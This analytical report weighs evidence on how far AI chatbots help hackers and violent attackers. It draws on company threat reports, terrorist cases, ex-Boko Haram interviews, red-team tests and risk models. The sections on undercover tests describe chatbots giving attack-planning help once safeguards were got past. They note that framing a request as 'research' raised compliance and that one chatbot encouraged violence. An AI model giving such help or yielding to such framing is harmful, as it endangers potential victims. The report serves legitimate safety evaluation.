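Google has an advantage over Anthropic in that it can sometimes see both the request and the attack, because it runs the Gemini models and also investigates break-ins and tracks hacking groups across the internet. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and login details. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts. This shows that the research served a real attack. The group could presumably have found the addresses by other means, so the uplift may have been only a few hours.

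Google's overall assessment has varied. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and begun "a new operational phase" by using novel AI-enabled malware in live operations. In February 2026 it described new malware of this kind as proof of concept and said it had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities". The earlier statement is far more alarming, but both can be true, because malware can be new without changing much.

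In May 2026 Google reported a more serious case, in which criminals were planning to attack many victims at once through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw was in a popular tool for administering computer systems and let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that an AI model, probably not Gemini, helped the criminals find the flaw and write the program that exploits it.

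There is good evidence that AI wrote the program, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. The program was full of textbook-style explanatory notes and included a severity score that the model had apparently invented. The same notes would appear if a person had found the flaw and then asked a chatbot to write the code. Google answers that the flaw was a contradiction in the software's logic, which language models are good at spotting and traditional scanning tools tend to miss. That makes AI discovery more likely, but human experts find such contradictions too.

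SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called it the first confirmed case, although Google had written only "we believe". The article also reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with their use of the exploit. Google thinks its intervention may have prevented the attack, and the software's maker has fixed the flaw. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. AI may well have given these criminals something they lacked, but there is no known harm to measure.

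By September such discoveries no longer looked isolated. Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used AI agents to search security products for flaws around the clock. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several in its own laboratory, but others may not be real, since a model that invents passwords can also invent flaws.

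### Familiar methods, lower costs

OpenAI has made more modest claims. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence of new tactics, or that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". Its February 2026 update covers romance scams and covert political influence more than hacking, and OpenAI stresses that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT write posts from invented Americans and Chinese immigrants. The same accounts used it for routine tasks, such as tidying lists of usernames and writing code to manage logins on several platforms.

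A model can pass OpenAI's test by inventing nothing new and still make an attacker much more dangerous by cutting the time or money each attempt takes. The tone of Anthropic's September report is far more worried than that of OpenAI's report from the year before, but Anthropic also found no operation that depended on an entirely novel technique. Anthropic says the economics have changed, with breaches finished in two or three hours and single operators handling dozens of victims. The two companies therefore disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. They were also describing different models and years, and models became much better at hacking in between.

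Emily Jia of ReliaQuest, a security firm that helps victims of attacks, draws on the firm's investigations and on criminal forums. She likewise finds that AI is making familiar attacks cheaper and faster but has not yet created new ones. Her evidence doesn't depend on which accounts an AI company caught. But investigators working for victims rarely see the attacker's chats, so they have to recognise AI by its style, as Google did. In several incidents attackers planted the same malicious program on six to eight computers within hours, though a script written by hand can also work quickly.

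The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency for computer security, judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient in the period up to 2027, but that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before then. The GTG-1002 operation, in which a human approved each important stage, fits that judgement. A government agency can draw on secret intelligence as well as companies' reports, so its judgement depends less on any one company's customers. But the public can't inspect that intelligence, so it is hard to say how much independent evidence the assessment adds.

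### Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminals also buy AI services from one another, and the adverts are unreliable. The sellers of Xanthorox advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could produce malware, ransomware and phishing material by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, connected by open-source software. Google shut down the accounts behind the service that it could identify, which it couldn't have done if the sellers had been running their own model.

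Google concludes that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones. A buyer of Xanthorox therefore got roughly the abilities of models that anyone could use, already set up and perhaps with the safeguards partly defeated. That could be worth paying for if those models would otherwise have refused the buyer's requests, but it is much less than the seller advertised. An analyst who counted such adverts as evidence of new weapons would overestimate the threat, as people did when they believed Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles.

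Some sellers of AI access don't provide the model they advertise. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but sent customers' questions to a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Free software may now matter more than these paid services. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents, but it had found no evidence that criminals were using such abilities in real attacks. By September, Anthropic had reported several operations that used publicly available attack frameworks or adaptations of them. These frameworks provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself, though the user still needs access to a capable model.

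### The attackers nobody sees

A company can only describe the attackers it catches, and careful ones are harder to catch. One member of the ShinyHunters extortion network described in Anthropic's September report had exposed his server's address and several of his passwords. If mistakes like these help investigators, the records will overrepresent careless attackers and could make attackers in general look less competent than they are.

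A company could estimate how many attackers its detectors miss by checking ordinary accounts at random, but this would be slow. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an undetected attacker, the company would have to review an average of 10,000 accounts to find one, and 300,000 to get a usable estimate.

Comparing two companies' lists might be easier. Suppose that Anthropic knows of 100 hacking groups that use both its models and Google's, that Google knows of 80 such groups, and that 20 appear on both lists. Anthropic has then found a quarter of Google's 80. If the companies find groups independently, Anthropic's 100 are also about a quarter of the total, which would be around 400. In practice the companies exchange intelligence, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low. It would still be a useful minimum, and no company appears to have published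 such an estimate.

Counting banned accounts is also a poor way to count attackers, because one attacker may appear many times or not at all. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one Chinese-linked group trying a program that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, and another using software that pools accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Banning one of these accounts does very little to hinder its user. For a month, the French-speaking hacktivist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the attacks were mixed in with the customers' own traffic.

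Attackers who divide their work between models are even harder to recognise. If someone researches a target with Gemini, writes the malware with Claude and drafts the emails with ChatGPT, each company sees only part of the plan and may judge that part harmless.

AI companies have no record of what people do with open models on their own computers. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in June 2025 that attackers would switch to such models within a year and that reports like OpenAI's would no longer capture their activity. Many attackers were still using Claude in August 2026, so company records still cover some of them. But nobody can say how many have switched, because the companies can't see those who did. The incentive to switch will grow as open models improve and companies block more requests.

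The September report says Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models. This could mean that the models' stricter safeguards are working, that attackers moved to models with weaker safeguards, or that the few who got through escaped notice.

### After the ban

Companies usually know least about whether an attacker's plans had any effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't follow an influence operation once it goes live, and relies on researchers and other platforms to find out what happened. In one case, a French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly any real readers responded. In another, a single user wrote Russian-aligned material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, which broadcast it daily. This second operation produced far less text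 but had an audience. Ranking the two by output would wrongly put the first ahead, because the amount they could write was not what limited their reach.

Blocked requests are even harder to interpret. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the company also stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. If the block worked, nobody will find out whether the person intended to do the laboratory work or could have done it.

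The attackers' own past could supply some of the missing baseline. Security companies have tracked a number of these groups for years, and know roughly how many victims they had and how long a break-in took before they adopted AI. Comparing those figures with the groups' later record would be weaker evidence than a controlled trial, because defences, targets and staff change too. But if a group went from breaking into two organisations a month to ten soon after adopting an AI agent, and similar groups without one did not, that would be much stronger evidence of a large uplift than any risk score.

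## Violent attackers who used chatbots, and investigators who posed as them

After a violent attack, police search the attacker's phone and computer, and they now often find conversations with a chatbot. In these cases we know how the plan ended, which AI companies' records usually don't include. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbot made any difference.

### Lists of cases

On 28 October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in Europe and North America. It includes only plots in which someone used generative AI to prepare an attack. ICCT's researchers left out propaganda, which they accept many extremists already make with AI.

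Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorists' use of the internet, keeps a longer list. In July 2026, its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counted more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The list is longer partly because it covers the whole world and includes mass violence without a terrorist motive. One of the deadliest cases is the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. According to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), the "in-house engineer" of the group behind the bombing had used both ChatGPT and YouTube for research.

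The total of 70 deaths includes everyone killed in attacks where AI played some part, whether or not the chatbots helped the attackers, so it doesn't measure how many deaths AI caused. The National nevertheless opens its article by claiming that the AI industry has already "facilitated deadly attacks".

### Five questions to ask of a case

Whether a chatbot mattered in a particular attack depends on the answers to five questions:

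- Could the attacker easily have found the information elsewhere?
- Did the chatbot change the method or the target?
- Did it save time?
- Did it strengthen the attacker's resolve?
- Would the attack have happened anyway?

A chatbot can provide uplift even when an attack would have happened anyway, by making it deadlier or making it happen sooner. Three American attacks from the first half of 2025 show how much investigators can find out about these effects.

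On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which caused only minor injuries to other people. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading the police. The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

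On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. According to the federal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, the FBI found that Bartkus had looked up explosives with an AI chat program. Prosecutors accused Park of sending Bartkus large quantities of chemicals and experimenting with him in his garage. Park died in custody that June, so the allegations never went to trial.

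A month earlier, on 17 April, two people died in the shooting at Florida State University, and police arrested a 20-year-old student. Mother Jones obtained his chat logs, which show ChatGPT answering a question about how to operate his gun less than three minutes before he opened fire. In earlier months he had told ChatGPT that he was lonely and that women hated him, and he had been suicidal. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which denies wrongdoing.

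| | Las Vegas | Palm Springs | Florida State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily found elsewhere? | Yes, according to OpenAI | Probably | Yes |
| Changed the method or target? | Unknown | Unknown | Not in the last exchange, which came too late |
| Saved time? | Probably | Probably | A minute or so |
| Strengthened resolve? | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly, over several months |
| Would have happened anyway? | Probably | Probably | Probably |

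The evidence for the answers in the bottom row differs by case. Livelsberger had military training. According to the complaint, Bartkus had a human partner who supplied materials and helped him practise, and a lack of materials or practice is more likely to hold an attacker back than a lack of facts. The Florida suspect was already armed and about to start shooting.

The Florida case also shows why a fact can be important to an attacker without giving him much uplift. If the gunman really didn't know how to make his gun fire, the answer may have mattered more than anything else he learned that day. But a search engine could have told him almost as quickly, so the chatbot may have added very little.

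None of the three cases shows clearly whether a chatbot strengthened an attacker's resolve. A more likely example is a school attack in Finland in May 2025, where a 16-year-old stabbed three girls after months of refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. A stabbing takes hardly any technical knowledge, so if the chatbot mattered, it was probably by helping him stay committed to the plan. The long preparation could equally mean that he was determined from the start and would have used a notebook if he had no chatbot.

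Police and prosecutors rarely need to know how an attacker would have managed without a chatbot, because to convict him, prosecutors have to prove what he did and what he meant to do. Court records will therefore contain much more about the use of AI than about uplift. Lawsuits against AI companies, such as those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, may produce better evidence of uplift because the victims' lawyers have a reason to show that the chatbot made a difference.

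### What former Boko Haram members say

In north-east Nigeria, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy asked 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), what AI had done for them. Dexter Ingram's *The handler was the app* dates her study to 10 July 2026 and reports 57 interviews.

In her own account, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, Juelich writes that the fighters had used the major chatbots since 2023. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander told her. "AI gives you accuracy." The fighters told her that AI helped them use captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, learn from failed attacks and keep their operations secret. They said it also played an important role in teaching them to arm drones.

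NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* reports that people linked to Islamic State ran training sessions on how to open accounts, phrase questions and get past safeguards. According to Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, terrorist groups switch between several chatbots, so a refusal from one company may do little to stop them.

ISWAP wanted its fighters to jump motorcycles over the trenches around a military base, as they had seen in a film, and a commander asked a chatbot how. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters, more than two-thirds of the riders, died in training and eight made the jump. Ingram adds that the group then took the base. The five questions make this a stronger case than any of the American ones, because AI seems to have helped the group adopt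 a new method. But the fighters still had to learn the jump itself by practice.

These interviews are the best evidence so far about an organised terrorist group, but they describe uplift as the members perceived it. People are poor judges of how much AI helped them, even when they have no reason to mislead. In the hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied, participants blamed the AI for failures that were often their own. A former fighter might also exaggerate to seem important, or say that an AI designed a bomb he designed himself. However, the interviews also mention the deaths of 18 comrades, which someone inventing a success story would probably leave out.

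The companies dispute some of the findings. According to the Croatian news site tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, which draws on The New York Times, Google reviewed the findings and concluded that Gemini's answers weren't specific enough to enable real misuse. Meta said the research mostly concerned older versions of its models. Google has information that Juelich doesn't, but it also has an interest in the conclusion, and an answer that looks vague to a reviewer may be enough for an experienced bomb-maker.

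Boko Haram was building bombs long before ChatGPT existed, so in principle researchers could compare how many people its bombs killed, or how often they failed to go off, before and after 2023. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the Islamic State trainers, who could have passed on their own expertise in the same sessions.

Juelich stresses that the group's use of AI remains conventional and has not led to a weapon of mass destruction, though some former members said the group had considered such weapons. The gains she describes are mostly small, but they could add up in an organisation that fights every week, whereas a lone attacker has only one attempt to improve.

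### Why cases can't give a rate

Nobody can tell from these cases how often chatbots help attackers, because chatbot use is now common, especially among young people. If 60% of people of a certain age use chatbots, about 60% of attackers that age will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on violence. The number of attackers with chat logs would also rise every year as more people signed up.

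Lists made up only of AI cases can't correct for this. Suppose that police learn of 100 plots in a year:

| | Plots | Ended in an attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotter used a chatbot | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Plotter did not | 40 | 10 | 25% |

In this invented example, the chatbots made no difference to whether a plot succeeded. A researcher who collected only the top row would still find 15 attacks by people who had consulted AI, and could fill a report with alarming details from their conversations.

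A man who gives up after a chatbot refuses him, or who loses interest because its advice doesn't work, will probably never come to the attention of the police or appear on a list of cases. Leaving out such people makes chatbots look more helpful than they are. But an attacker who deletes his chats, or runs an open model on his own computer, may be recorded as someone who didn't use AI, which makes chatbots look less helpful. Foiled plots can also overstate how often plotters use AI, because a company may report a chatbot user to the police, but no company sees notes made on paper.

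Police could fix part of the problem with little effort by recording, for every plot they uncover, whether the plotter used a chatbot and for what. Researchers could then compare plots that involved a chatbot with those that didn't, looking at how long they took to prepare and how many succeeded. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who plan with a chatbot may be younger or less skilled than people who don't.

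### Testers who posed as attackers

Investigators can test chatbots without waiting for an attack by pretending to plan one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, did this with CNN. Tech Against Terrorism did it on a larger scale, and so did the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress.

| Testers | Chatbots | Method | Main result | Comparison with web search |
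|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | 10, in late 2025 | 720 responses to people posing as 13-year-old boys | Help in about 75% of responses | Apparently none |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 27, published July 2026 | Almost 2,500 single questions | Usable help in about a third of responses | Testers judged answers against a quick search |
| GAO | 4, in spring 2026 | Up to 12 hours with each | Attack plans with help from all four | None |

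All three tests measured whether the chatbots complied with requests. Only Tech Against Terrorism tried to judge whether the answers added anything to what a web search would find, and none of the tests included people doing the same task with a search engine but no chatbot.

### Boys of 13

The CCDH testers claimed to be boys in the United States and Ireland, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). They hinted at violent intent, then asked for practical help with attacks such as school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) notes that they used the chatbots' default free versions, as a real teenager might.

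Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots discouraged the tester in only 12% of responses on average, though Claude did so in 76%. AI CERTs reports 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot, which is enough to distinguish Claude from Perplexity but not to rank chatbots that differ by a few percentage points.

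These figures are damning for products that children use. A chatbot should not help a 13-year-old who talks about killing classmates choose a weapon, even if the information is on the first page of Google. But the figures are weak evidence of uplift, because much of the help concerned places to attack and ordinary weapons, which people could find on maps and shopping sites. Perplexity's perfect score may mostly reflect what the web already offers, since Perplexity is a search engine that summarises web pages.

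Mark Follman of Mother Jones, who has studied mass shootings for 14 years, ran a smaller test on ChatGPT in April 2026. The safeguards held when he first hinted at violence. He then opened a new account in about a minute and tried a similar approach, and the chatbot went along with him for most of a 20-minute conversation. A threat assessment expert with decades of experience thought the test was realistic.

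One conversation can't show how often this happens, but the contrast between the two accounts matters for interpreting any refusal rate. If a chatbot refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since some requests will always fail, but a persistent user will still succeed more often than the 20% average for a single attempt.

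### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism based its questions on real cases and asked each one once, with no follow-up. The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content, and a careless grader would have counted these responses as refusals. Two open models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

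How often the models refused depended heavily on the subject and the wording. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of guns. Calling the same request "research" raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The technical content of the answer is the same whoever receives it, so this jump shows how much the models relied on what users said about their intentions.

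The organisation says around a third of the responses gave usable uplift "beyond what is easily found by web search". DW gives the figure as 32%. But 43% of responses were not full refusals, so at least some of those must have been useless to an attacker. Counting them all as usable help would have overstated it by about a third.

This makes the benchmark more informative than a plain refusal test, but the standard of comparison is low. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* describes it as whether a chatbot gives more than a quick Google search. A person planning to kill people may spend weeks searching. Much of the apparent uplift over a few minutes of searching could disappear in a comparison with a few days of searching, though the chatbot would still save time. The benchmark also scores answers that nobody tried to use.

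Claude scored 98 out of 100, the safest of the four best-known chatbots, ahead of Gemini (90), ChatGPT (86) and Grok (83). But LBC reports that the testers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer setting of the others, so the ranking deserves less weight than the overall result.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its findings a conservative floor because it asked single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 uses of AI it had identified. That is reasonable for compliance, since a user who keeps trying will get more answers. But the findings aren't necessarily a floor for uplift, which could be smaller than the one-third share of answers suggests if attackers already know the material or get stuck at some other step.

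### The GAO's attack plans

The GAO's test was the most realistic of the three because its investigators kept going until they had a plan. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the investigation, and the agency released its report on 18 November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the companies' knowledge. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) adds that they randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid.

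All four chatbots resisted at some point, and the investigators got around the safeguards each time with common techniques. They then checked the results through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's information technology audits, told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*) that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the device would detonate.

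The GAO called the plans largely viable, though they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked barriers and an attack date when the intended event wasn't taking place. For safety, the investigators did not test every instruction.

The chatbot's share of each plan is uncertain because the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate these from ChatGPT's contribution. The investigators were also professionals who knew how to get past safeguards, unlike typical novices. The tests show that a capable person can assemble such a plan with a chatbot's help, but they don't establish Hassan's stronger claim that a terrorist can log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook".

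The most important objection here came from Anthropic, which pointed out that the GAO had set no baseline without a model and so had not measured uplift (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

That answer doesn't fit well with the GAO's own summary. There, the GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new" and says that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". The hours were measured, but the weeks and months are apparently an estimate. That estimate was the number most worth checking, because if it is right, the chatbots provided a large uplift by saving time.

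The agency could easily have checked this by giving the same two scenarios to a few more investigators with a search engine and no chatbot, recording how long they took, and asking the bomb squad commander to judge all the plans without knowing which were made with a chatbot. RAND ran a similar comparison for mock biological attacks and found no significant difference, but bombs are a different problem and chatbots are far better now.

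The companies said their safeguards had improved since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. That is somewhat reassuring, but a rerun repeats the old requests word for word. A real attacker who was refused would rephrase the question, as the GAO's investigators did.

OpenAI also said that only three responses had fallen short of its policies. If those are three of the 325, about 99% of the responses the investigators received complied with the policies, yet the investigators ended up with a plan that the GAO considered usable. Either those three responses mattered a great deal, or a person can put together an attack largely from answers that look harmless. A company that checks each response separately would miss an attack put together that way.

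In a separate request in March, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had asked the GAO what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorist activities. The tests also leave that question open, because investigators who have no wish to hurt anyone can show what a chatbot will provide but not what an extremist would do with it.

### Encouragement and speed

Many people who study violence think search engines are a poor comparison for chatbots, because a chatbot can praise a user's plan as well as supply information. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use does for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts to action. They described dangerous cases in which tactical advice and fawning encouragement had fed delusions and sped up planning, though others intervened before anyone was hurt.

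Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, makes a similar argument about time, writing that a user can go "within minutes" from a vague impulse to a more detailed plan. Slower planning gives a person more time to change his mind and other people more time to notice. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that somebody notices and intervenes. A plot that takes eight weeks to prepare then has a 43% chance of going unnoticed, and one that takes two weeks has an 81% chance. Cutting the preparation from eight weeks to two would nearly double an attacker's chance of getting as far as the attack, even if he learned only what he could have found in a library.

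The calculation holds only if research takes up most of the time before an attack. The slow build-up of the plots in the Secret Service study suggests that for many attackers it doesn't. Someone who has to save up for a gun or wait for a birthday won't attack sooner because he finished his research sooner. Using a chatbot also creates a record that the company may notice, but a person who confides in a chatbot may stop confiding in friends, who might have raised the alarm.

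Encouragement is a different problem because it acts on a person's intent, which uplift trials leave out. The undercover tests come closer to addressing it. They show that chatbots often fail to discourage violence, and CCDH recorded seven cases in which Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, actively encouraged it. But the tests don't show how this affects someone who is really considering an attack.

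The evidence that talking to a chatbot has an effect on would-be attackers comes from specialists' recollections of cases, with no comparison group. They see people who became dangerous and rarely meet those who vented to a chatbot and felt better. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues offer some support, though the effect they measured had mostly faded by the follow-up. Nightly conversations over months would provide many chances to renew it.

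Researchers could safely study part of this by asking volunteers to plan something demanding but harmless, such as a long solo journey, and randomly assigning them to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one or a search engine. If far more of the flattered group set off, the specialists' account would become much more credible, although going on a journey is very different from committing murder.

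## Expert estimates and risk models

A laboratory trial can show that AI helps people grow cells, and a company's records can show that hackers ask it for malware, but neither tells a government how much harm to expect next year. Analysts who want that figure combine such findings in a risk model and ask experts to estimate whatever nobody has measured. Most of these models multiply four quantities:

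$$\text{expected harm per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

### A four-step attack

An attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets through every step, so the chance of success is itself a product. Suppose that an attack has four steps, with chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5:

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.0025$$

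The attacker's overall chance of success is 0.0025, or one in 400. If AI raises the chance of success at the first step from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 0.0045, which is 1.8 times as high. If AI raises one of the bottlenecks from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall chance triples to 0.0075. The second kind of help adds fewer percentage points to its step but raises the overall chance more, because a chance of 0.5 can at most double. If one step has no chance of success, perhaps because the attacker can't get the organism, help with the other steps doesn't raise the overall chance.

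The number of people who try matters just as much. If 1,000 people make one attempt each, the model predicts 2.5 successes. If AI encourages another 1,000 equally able people to try, it predicts 5, which is more than the 4.5 from help with the first step but less than the 7.5 from help with the bottleneck. If all 2,000 make two attempts each, it predicts 10. Controlled trials can't measure this effect, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

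Multiplying the average chance of success at each step gives the right overall chance only if the steps are independent. They usually aren't, because the same able people tend to do well throughout. In Hong's laboratory trial, 55% of the people without AI grew the cells, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. Multiplying these gives 1.2%, but 6.6% completed all three.

Correlation can also make uplift disappear. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled enough to pass both hard steps in the example every time, and the others always fail both. The average chance of passing each hard step is still 0.1, but the chance of passing both is now 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the whole attack succeeds ten times as often as multiplying the averages would give. If AI then gets enough unskilled people through the first hard step to raise its average to 0.3, the model predicts three times as many successes,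 but the actual number doesn't change because the people AI helped all fail at the second hard step.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The most detailed public model of this kind dates from December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of attack. They classed the attackers on a five-level scale from RAND:

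| Level | Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Diverting a company's invoice payments |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data for extortion; stealing logins to sell |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading a company's online services; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
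| OC4 | A leading hacking institution | Cutting off power from a regional utility; the same from a major one |
| OC5 | The top unit of a leading state | Stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer |

For each attack, the team first estimated the damage attackers would do with little or no AI, using press reports, police and government statistics, and figures from security companies. An outside expert reviewed each model. The team published one example in full, on ransomware attacks against small firms, in which attackers lock a firm's files until it pays. This example shows how much guesswork the estimates require.

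Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers by starting with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups attacked small firms, that 40% of the remainder both locked and stole data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. That left about ten groups. They had three figures for the number of attempts per group each year: 150 based on what ten people could manage, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200.

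Published statistics were often useless for this purpose. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean each criminal involved made more than 400 a day. The team suspected that such sources count every phishing email or automated scan as an attack.

Multiplying the most likely values for the technical steps gives an attempt about a 6% chance of getting through all of them, and the team thought that about 30% of victims would then pay. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore collect about 38 ransoms a year. The full model instead draws each input at random from the range an expert considered plausible, repeats this many times and gives the spread of the results.

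The team also tried to account for correlation between steps by asking experts how likely attackers who had passed one step were to pass the next. This is the right question, but it is hard to answer. In the example of the skilled tenth, everyone who passes the first hard step also passes the second. Once AI helps unskilled people pass the first step, only a third of those who pass it also pass the second. An expert estimating AI's effect on the second step would therefore have to lower the estimate, even though AI hasn't made that step harder.

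### What AI added, and where it seemed to subtract

To estimate uplift, the team described the hardest hacking task from one of two benchmarks that an AI model could solve, and asked how each input would change if attackers had that model. It did this for the best AI of October 2025 and for a future AI that could solve every task. It assumed that attackers could use the AI without safeguards, and it left out defenders' responses. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage.

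The best AI of 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the amateur who diverts invoices. AI that could solve every benchmark task would raise the estimates considerably further. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The main cause of the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The 2025 estimates are already out of date, since they were made before any model had completed AISI's 32-step attack.

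In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, AI lowered the estimated damage. The estimators said this was because AI tools would hinder or mislead such attackers. That can happen, as when Claude gave the GTG-1002 group passwords that didn't work. But attackers can stop using AI if it hinders them, so it should rarely reduce the damage for long.

Murray and colleagues give a second reason, which has nothing to do with hacking. Suppose that, without AI, a group could make anywhere from 0 to 100 attacks a year, most likely 10. The formula that the team used for such quantities puts the average at

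$$\frac{0 + 4 \times 10 + 100}{6} \approx 23$$

If an estimator then gives a range of 5 to 15 with AI, the average falls to 10. The estimated damage drops by more than half, even though the estimator still considers 10 attacks most likely. The simulated estimators often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way, so at least part of the apparent fall is an artefact of that narrowing.

### Human and simulated experts

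Those estimators were mostly experts simulated by an AI model. The team invited 43 human cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, discussed them with the others in a workshop and then made them again. This took so long that the human experts covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

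For the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The two groups differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these gaps, so the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large.

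This could mean that the other eight scenarios understate the danger, as the team suspects, or that the human experts overstated it. Nobody knows the true figure, so agreement with the human experts doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate. Both groups also made plain mistakes. One human expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones.

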